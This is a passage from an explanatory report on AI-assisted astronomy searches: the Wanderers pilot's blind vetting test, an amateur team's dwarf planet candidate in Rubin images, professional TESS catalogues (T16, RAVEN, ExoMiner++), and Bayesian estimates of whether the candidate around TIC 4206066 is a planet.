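The pilot also found 301 single dips, and none passed the checks either. Many occurred at the same moment on many stars, which suggested the spacecraft had caused them. Many others came from giant stars, where a planet's dip would be too small to see. Even Jupiter would block only about 100 ppm of the light from a star ten times as wide as the Sun. The rest included short gaps in the data and the low points of naturally variable stars.

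AI vetters caught several of these problems, and the team turned each one into an automatic check. It then tested the checks on known planets to make sure they did not reject real ones. These checks are probably the pilot's most useful product, because the team can use them to reject the same kinds of false signals in later batches with almost no extra work. The team plans to focus on Sun-like stars next.

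Finding no candidates among 1,998 stars is weak evidence about how common undiscovered planets are. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 star in 670 in this sample has a new candidate that the method would accept. Byrd's yield and Rabtsevich's single candidate from 126,000 stars are both far below that limit. At Byrd's rate, a batch of this size would contain 0.005 candidates on average, so an empty result is expected. A much larger empty search would be more informative if the team also measured how many planets its method misses.

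Wanderers did test its vetting on signals with known answers. The team collected 100 TESS signals whose true causes astronomers had already established, wrote down the scoring rules and sealed the answer key before any agent saw the data. The results were:

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| LEO-Vetter, an existing automatic tool, with its pixel test | 80% |
| Single AI agents (three models, each working alone) | 83–86% |
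| Two models, with a stronger model breaking ties | 93% |

The single agents did not meet the standard the team had set in advance. The team added the tie-breaking arrangement as an exploratory test and wants to repeat it on new signals before relying on the 93%. Because there were only 100 cases, each figure has an uncertainty of 5 to 8 percentage points.

A majority vote among three models that are each right 85% of the time would be right about 94% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and 85% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. The measured 93% is close to 94%, which is mildly encouraging for checking one model's answers with another, as Rabtsevich did. The evidence is weak because the stronger model may simply be better at difficult cases. The test also does not cover errors in the agents' own choice of data, because the models judged signals that someone else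 had prepared.

Even if vetting were 93% accurate, astronomers would still have many false signals to rule out. Suppose that ten of 1,000 signals are planets, and that the vetting is right 93% of the time for both planets and false signals. It would pass about nine planets and 69 false signals.

Wanderers has written stricter rules for its volunteer programme. At least two contributors will judge each candidate without seeing each other's answers. The project will weight each agent's verdicts by its performance on hidden test cases. It will rule a candidate out or pass it on as a likely planet only if agents from at least two AI companies agree. An agent that cannot run a test must leave the answer blank, so that the test is not counted as passed. In the project's trials, an agent took one to three minutes to reach a full verdict. The programme's first large job will be to give second opinions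 on thousands of existing TESS candidates. The programme had not yet opened at the end of November 2026.

### A possible dwarf planet in Rubin images

Software engineers Joshua Wolk and Luke Farritor and AI researcher Will DePue searched for slow-moving objects beyond Neptune. *Amateurs Used Claude to Find a Possible Dwarf Planet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they used Claude and other commercial models to write code that searches images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. The observatory took the images in April and May 2025, while engineers were still preparing the telescope for regular work.

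Such an object can be detected because it appears to move against the background stars. At 79 AU, about twice Pluto's average distance, it appears to move at most slightly under two arcseconds an hour, and nearly all of that motion comes from the Earth's movement. The team found a candidate in a crowded strip of the Milky Way, where background stars easily hide a faint moving object.

*Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate* (Wolk, 2026) describes a week in which the team found no trace of the object in older surveys. Wolk considered this very suspicious for something that large. Then Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released during the project, spotted a bug in the team's orbit code.

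A huge number of orbits fit two months of observations, and their predicted positions spread further apart the further back they are traced. After fixing the bug, the team compared 49.5 billion possible orbits with old public images. One orbit matched, and the team used it to find the object in 13 images that two other telescopes had taken between 2013 and 2019. That orbit fits all the old and new positions to within 0.08 arcseconds.

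The published orbit is at least internally consistent. The object's distance from the Sun ranges from 32 to 79 AU, with a midpoint of 55.5 AU. By Kepler's third law, an orbit of that size takes about 413 years (55.5^1.5), close to the 410 years Wolk reports.

The size is much less certain, because the images record only how much sunlight the object reflects. A small, bright surface can look the same as a large, dark one. GeekRadar's *Thirteen archive images helped trace a dwarf planet candidate* (2026) explains that the widely reported diameter of 590 km depends on this assumption. For a fixed brightness,

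diameter = 590 km × √(0.12 / fraction of light reflected)

The team assumed that the object's surface reflects 12% of the light that hits it. The object's likely width is 462 to 707 km, where the lower figure corresponds to a surface that reflects about 20% and the upper figure to one that reflects about 8%. If the surface reflected only 4%, the object would be slightly over 1,000 km wide.

A dwarf planet must be massive enough for gravity to pull it into a round shape. Wolk calls his object a borderline case and says its shape is still unknown, but Faisal described it as large enough to have become roughly spherical.

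In the main outside check, Mario Jurić, who leads the Rubin Observatory's solar system team, examined the data with the observatory's verification system and concluded that the object is probably real, according to 凤凰网's *在太阳系隐藏了12年！三名业余研究者借助AI找到神秘天体* (2026), which cites a *Scientific American* report of November 29. Wolk also thanks Joseph Murtagh and Colin Orion Chandler, astronomers at the University of Washington, for further analysis.

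Other people cannot repeat the search from Wolk's account, because he published no code with it and does not explain how the program picked out the object or how many archive images it searched.

The number of images the team checked matters because it tried 49.5 billion orbits. Suppose each image has a 5% chance of containing an unrelated speck of light at the predicted position. If the team checked 13 images and all of them matched, chance would produce such a result in fewer than one in a million searches. If it checked 26 images and 13 matched, chance would produce about three such orbits. With a 1% chance per image, a false match would be extremely unlikely even with 26 images. The close fit, to 0.08 arcseconds, suggests that the chance is closer to 1%, but to check this, outsiders need the full list of images, including those where the object should have appeared but did not.

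Matthew Holman, a professional astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, had made a similar find a month earlier. *Scientists may have found new dwarf planet* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that on October 13, 2026, he ran software for detecting distant moving objects on Rubin observations and found a body now known as 2026 ED138. He recalled that he "immediately started checking whether I or the code had done something wrong". Scientists then located it in more than 20 Rubin observations from March to July. Its diameter is as uncertain as that of Wolk's object, with estimates from about 600 to 1,500 km.

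LSST:UK's *First dwarf planet candidate discovered by Rubin* (2026) reports that the International Astronomical Union's Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official list of small bodies in the solar system, announced Holman's observations. Wolk's team also filed its object with the Center but was still waiting for a designation when he wrote his account on November 11.

### How well the searches can be checked

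The four cases compare as follows, with entries for Bond and Byrd drawn from press summaries of OpenAI's post:

| Search | Test on known objects | Outside check | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | Recovered 10 known planets, out of an unstated total | SETI Institute astronomer found the two leading signals again | Outline |
| Byrd | None mentioned | None mentioned | Outline |
| Wanderers | Blind test on 100 known signals | No candidates to check | Documented method and public tools |
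| Wolk's team | None mentioned | Jurić checked the Rubin data, and two other astronomers did further analysis | Outline, without code |

The possible dwarf planet has the strongest evidence. The archive images came from other telescopes, so a fault in Rubin's camera could not have produced them. Every planet signal here depends on one telescope's measurements, or on archives that nobody has reported checking. The dwarf planet candidate is also easier to follow up, because a large telescope can photograph it at its predicted position, while nobody can photograph the planets that Bond or Rabtsevich may have found.

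Of these searches, Wanderers tested most thoroughly how often its method goes wrong, although it found nothing. Similar tests could strengthen the case for TIC 4206066 with little effort. The 126,000 stars that Rabtsevich searched must include some with known planets, and the share of those planets that his agents recovered would give a first estimate of how well the search worked. If he reran the search on scrambled light curves, which contain no real repeating dips, he could also estimate how many false signals it produces.

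The orbit bug is a warning for all such projects. Wolk's team had good reason to suspect an error because a large object was missing from old surveys. People are less likely to look for bugs when they get the result they hoped for. An agent will look for errors only if someone asks it to, but it will do so as readily after a success as after a failure.

### Missing failures and interested sources

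No one can calculate a success rate from these cases, because no one knows how many similar searches failed. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an AI agent to find a planet, and ten of them mistake a false signal for one. If those ten announce a discovery and the other 990 say nothing, the public will hear of ten discoveries and no failures, even though no one found a planet.

Publishing an empty result, as Wanderers did, is unusual for that reason. The GJ 774 preprint also helps, because Tripp disclosed how many signals his agent discarded. Wolk describes the week his team spent looking for the object in older images without finding it, but doesn't say whether the team had tried other searches first. He says "many exciting astronomy announcements" are to come.

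Bond's and Byrd's stories have a further problem, because they come from OpenAI, which makes the tools. OpenAI chose which users to feature, one of whom works there, and it has little reason to publicise a customer whose search found nothing. Gajjar's encouraging comment also reached the public through OpenAI's post. This doesn't make the signals false, and the post describes them as places for professional astronomers to look more closely. OpenAI had published another favourable story about an astronomer in June, *How an astrophysicist uses Codex to help simulate black holes* (2026), in which Chi-kwan Chan of the University of Arizona uses Codex to refine and test his algorithms.

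Within three days, news outlets had retold OpenAI's post in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, but they added little new evidence. The headline of TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) dropped the word "amateur", which could make readers think professionals had made the finds.

In Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy*, an amateur writing without a company's involvement describes having AI build a system over a weekend to search a few hundred images of one patch of sky for planets. The job took less time than the 12 to 15 hours his usual software had needed to process a single night's data. His account is evidence that agents make a search quicker to build, but a faster search can also produce false signals more quickly.

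## Large professional searches and the odds that a candidate is a planet

Professional teams search the same public TESS data with software built to find planets. Three recent projects, T16, RAVEN and ExoMiner++, have found thousands of candidates, and one of their catalogues may already list TIC 4206066. How earlier candidates turned out also gives a rough idea of how likely it is that a planet causes the star's dips.

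### Three searches of TESS data

*The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) covers the most stars, with 83.7 million light curves of 54.4 million stars from TESS's first year. Its software looked for repeating dips and sorted the light curves into planetary transits, eclipsing stars and stars with no clear signal. It then dropped signals weaker than 10 times the noise, objects more than 2.5 times as wide as Jupiter, and dips that seemed to come from a neighbouring star. The team inspected the remaining 50,000 or so by eye.

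The final catalogue has 11,554 candidates, of which 1,052 were already known. Of the 10,502 new ones, 10,091 have repeated dips and 411 have only one dip. Roth and colleagues warn that they could not examine each signal thoroughly, so the list may contain more eclipsing stars than usual.

They used seven velocity measurements from a telescope in Chile to confirm that one of the new candidates, TIC 183374187, is a planet. It has about 0.56 times Jupiter's mass and orbits every 5.06 days. The search can therefore find real planets, but one promising target isn't enough to estimate how often its candidates are real.

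Lastovka, Barclay and colleagues (2026), in *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates From a TESS Faint Star Transit*, later examined 206 T16 signals in one of their survey fields. They judged 89 to be false alarms, meaning noise or instrumental effects, 83 to be false positives, and 11 to be false positives from nearby stars. They did not reject the remaining 23, or 11%. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, but the two teams disagree about most of the signals.

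RAVEN, developed at the University of Warwick, is more selective. The same program finds signals, vets them and calculates the probabilities needed for validation. It searched 2.2 million stars observed in TESS's first four years for planets with periods of 0.5 to 16 days. Universe Today reports 2,170 candidates, roughly half of them new, and 118 newly validated planets. Most of the 118 were already candidates, and 31 were new detections.

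ExoMiner++, from NASA's Ames Research Center, sorts the threshold-crossing events that NASA's software has already found, rather than searching for dips itself. Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025) ran it on 147,568 events of unknown cause, and it classified 7,330 as planet candidates (*ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler*).

Wright described this result as a NASA model identifying "around 7,000 exoplanets". The NASA article he links to calls them candidates that need follow-up observations. Even as a count of candidates, 7,000 is too high, because NASA's software often detects the same dip several times in different stretches of data. The 7,330 events represent 1,987 possible planets, made up of 1,868 existing TOIs, 69 existing community candidates and 50 new candidates.

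The model was more useful for narrowing the existing list. Of 2,506 TOIs that astronomers still considered candidates, it classed 1,797 as likely planets, so astronomers might leave the other 709 until later.

### Trained classifiers and coding agents

The programs behind these searches are trained on examples with known answers. In *ExoMiner++ 2.0*, Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues (2026) used about 129,000 labelled events, 5.6% of them caused by planets. They divided the events into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. They kept all events from each star in the same part, so the model was never tested on a star it had been trained on.

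Researchers make artificial examples when real ones are scarce. Roth and colleagues had only 91 usable light curves of known candidates around faint stars, so they inserted 8,517 artificial transits into real light curves. RAVEN's developers simulated hundreds of thousands of planets and other events that look like planets.

In a test on labelled examples withheld from training, T16's main classifier correctly identified 87% of transits, misclassified 7% as eclipsing stars and missed the other 6%. The test included only transits that the search software had already found at the right period, and many of the real examples were unconfirmed candidates. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise TESS candidates, some of which may not be planets.

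T16's later filters lose far more. Of 1,629 known TOIs with strong enough signals, the full process missed 766, including 86 confirmed planets. To measure the losses properly, the team would have to insert artificial planets and repeat the whole search several times, and the original search took about six months.

A general coding agent such as Claude Code has no comparable error rate for planet searches, because it writes a new program for each job. Rabtsevich could have measured one for his own search, but the press reports do not mention that he did. He could also have had a coding agent run ExoMiner++, which is free to download. However, ExoMiner++ cannot yet find signals in raw data, so it could score TIC 4206066 only after NASA's software, or someone running a similar search, had detected the dip and prepared the measurements that the model needs.

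### Is the signal new?

It is unclear whether anyone found the signal before Rabtsevich. Wright calls the possible planet "unidentified" but doesn't describe a search of existing catalogues. No public report on TIC 4206066 mentions an earlier catalogue entry, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because most entries in a catalogue of thousands never get their own report.

For GJ 774, Tripp checked the lists of TOIs and community candidates, two general exoplanet catalogues, the RAVEN and ExoMiner++ results, and an index of papers about each star. A proper check of TIC 4206066 should use these sources as well as T16 and the lists of threshold-crossing events. It should also cover half and double the period, 1.59 and 6.36 days.

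The signal's absence from some of these catalogues would mean little:

- T16 probably has a light curve of the star, since the 2018 observations fall in TESS's first year. But it required a signal 10 times the noise in a single sector, and the earlier estimate for eight dips was 9.3. T16 also counts slow variations as noise, which would lower the ratio further. It found only 11 possible planets between one and two times as wide as the Earth.
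- RAVEN is a better place to look, because it covers the right period and includes data from both 2018 and 2020. The star would still have to be among the 2.2 million searched.
- ExoMiner++ 2.0 used full-frame searches from Sectors 36 to 72, which TESS observed from 2021 to 2023. Rabtsevich's data come from before and after those years.

The event lists could be the most informative. MIT makes light curves for all stars down to magnitude 13.5, according to Lastovka and colleagues, so its software should have searched a star of about eighth magnitude. The lists can also include detections that did not become TOIs, such as the GJ 774 signal. T16 found 3,338 candidates in MIT's brightness range. The mission's software had detected the vast majority of them, but 2,479 of the 3,338 were not TOIs.

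If an event list includes TIC 4206066 with a 3.18-day period, Rabtsevich was not the first to detect the dip, though he may have been the first person to take it seriously. The entry would also be evidence that the signal is real, because different software had found it. If a vetter had rejected it, the reason could settle whether the candidate is a planet. If no list includes it, the dip may be weaker than the earlier estimate suggests.

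### Why confirmed divided by candidates is not the success rate

TESS had found more than 8,000 planet candidates as of October 2026, according to Lastovka and colleagues. That month, IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* announced that confirmed planets from TESS data had passed 1,000. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's total for all telescopes reached 6,445.

Most of the 8,000 candidates have no verdict yet, so dividing 1,000 by 8,000 doesn't give the chance that a candidate is a planet. The result, about 12%, counts every undecided candidate as a failure. Counting them all as planets would be just as arbitrary and would give about 90%.

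A better estimate uses only candidates that astronomers have confirmed or rejected. Published counts of rejected candidates are incomplete, but Martinho and colleagues give one for objects that NASA's software detected in two-minute data. By September 2025, astronomers had confirmed 546 of these as new planets and rejected 638 as false positives, so 46% of the candidates with a known outcome were planets. The percentage excludes another 546 planets that other telescopes had found before TESS, because including them would make TESS candidates look more reliable than they are.

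The 46% has its own biases. Astronomers tend to observe the most promising candidates first, which raises the figure. They can also identify a pair of eclipsing stars with two quick spectra, whereas confirming a small planet may take dozens of precise ones, so small planets are likely to be overrepresented among the undecided candidates.

### How vetting changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of passing a test. In terms of odds, meaning the number of planets for each false positive, it is:

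odds after passing = odds before × (share of planets that pass / share of false positives that pass)

Martinho and colleagues give an example with 1,000 events, 56 of them from planets. With a strict cut-off, the older ExoMiner++ model would pass 45 of the 56 planet events (80%) and 2 of the 944 others (0.2%). Passing therefore multiplies the odds that an event comes from a planet by about 380, raising the probability from 5.6% to about 96% (45 of 47).

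Most of the other 944 events are easy to recognise, however, because they come from noise or ordinary changes in a star's brightness. Passing is much weaker evidence against the false positives that trouble astronomers most. Valizadegan and colleagues measured how often their best-performing version of ExoMiner++ recognised each kind. At the normal cut-off, it passes 95% of planets, which gives the following results:

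| Cause of the false signal | Share that passes | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a planet, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or a variable star | 0.1% | about 950 | 99.9% |
| Catalogued eclipsing pair | 0.3% | about 320 | 99.7% |
| Candidate that astronomers later rejected | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Stellar companion revealed by spectra | 23% | 4 | 81% |
| Planet crossing a nearby star instead | 58% | 1.7 | 62% |

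The last two rows are based on small samples of 240 and 92 events. TESS data are also least useful in these cases, because a small companion star can look just like a giant planet and TESS's pixels are large.

Better software only partly solves this problem. For version 2.0, the team added a map of known neighbouring stars, and the model then correctly identified 94% of false positives from nearby stars, up from 92%. But the share of real planets it correctly identified fell from 91.2% to 86.5%.

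The rule also applies to T16. The known TOIs it recovered include 169 confirmed planets and 76 false positives. Those it missed despite strong enough signals include 86 planets and 166 false positives. T16 therefore recovered 66% of these planets and 31% of these false positives, so being in its catalogue roughly doubles the odds that a signal is a planet, for signals that had already become TOIs.

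### The odds for TIC 4206066

Short-period planets are common enough that Rabtsevich's search had a real chance of finding one. RAVEN's results indicate that 8–10% of Sun-like stars have a close-in planet, according to Universe Today. If 5–10% of those planets transit, a sample of 126,000 Sun-like stars would contain roughly 500 to 1,300 transiting planets, although many would be too small, or their stars too faint, for TESS to detect.

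The proposed size of TIC 4206066's possible planet, 1.4 Earth radii, also fits what astronomers know about such orbits. Planets as large as Neptune are rare at periods of about two to four days, and only 0.08% of Sun-like stars have a planet in this gap, known as the Neptunian desert. The possible planet is far too small to belong to that group.

No published success rate covers candidates of exactly this size and period, so an estimate must use broader groups. Of the T16 signals that Lastovka and colleagues checked, 11% passed. Dips that recur in three sets of data are unlikely to be false alarms, so it is fair to leave out the 89 signals classed as false alarms. Of the remaining 117, 23 passed, or 20%. Among TESS candidates whose status is settled, the success rate is higher, at 46%.

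A reasonable estimate is therefore that the candidate at TIC 4206066 has between a one in five and a one in two chance of being a planet. This assumes that Rabtsevich's tests were about as good as the vetting used for those two groups, and that the dips in the older data are as clear as he reports.

The comparison is rough because the groups contain very different objects. Gas giants make up 97.7% of T16's candidates, and a small star can be the same size as a gas giant. A star can mimic a planet of 1.4 Earth radii only in a grazing or diluted eclipse, unless it is a white dwarf, the Earth-sized remnant of a dead star. This difference favours TIC 4206066. But a shallow dip is harder to measure, so tests for a second eclipse or a nearby source are less conclusive.

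If NASA's software detects the dip in the November data and ExoMiner++ classes it as a planet, the estimate should rise. The factor of 9 for candidates that astronomers later rejected would raise a 20% chance to 69% and a 46% chance to 89%. Even 89% is well short of the roughly 99% required for validation.

### What AI adds when telescope time is scarce

Rabtsevich and Hardegree-Ullman emphasize different but compatible points about AI. Rabtsevich credits it with making his two-week search possible, and contrasts that work with the spreadsheets that took up much of his working time a couple of years ago. Hardegree-Ullman expects AI to help more with searching and basic vetting than with confirmation, which depends on scarce telescope time.

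Faint stars can take much of that time, and about 70% of T16's candidates orbit stars fainter than magnitude 13.5. Roth and colleagues estimate that one useful velocity measurement of a Jupiter-mass planet on a ten-day orbit around a 16th-magnitude star would take 0.8 hours, compared with about 820 hours for a planet of ten Earth masses. TIC 4206066 is bright enough to avoid this problem.

Ruling out false positives takes less telescope time. Two rough spectra per star could reveal many of the eclipsing pairs in T16's catalogue. Roth and colleagues calculate that this would take 11 hours of exposure for all 11,143 candidates with repeated dips. They call this a strict lower bound because it leaves out the time spent pointing the telescope and reading out the data. If that added five minutes per spectrum, the total would be more than 1,800 hours, or about 200 nine-hour nights.

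AI has already helped confirm planets, in the broad sense of "confirm" that catalogues use. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TIC 206466666 Overview* lists a planet of 2.15 Earth radii as confirmed and credits the RAVEN search. Hardegree-Ullman's doubts apply better to general tools such as Claude Code, and to planets that need new observations. RAVEN's developers could validate planets by calculation because they had tested their program on a very large set of simulated signals. They still left about 2,000 candidates for others to examine.

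The number of confirmed planets is growing quickly, but the number of candidates is growing faster. Roth and colleagues reported a total of 760 confirmed TESS planets in March 2026, so the total rose by at least 240 in seven months. If half of T16's 10,502 new candidates were planets, confirming them at that pace would take about 13 years.

Scientists in other fields describe a similar imbalance. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers are the scientists' own impressions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that faster work at the early stages moves the bottleneck to testing and checking. Google, which sells AI tools, took part in the research.
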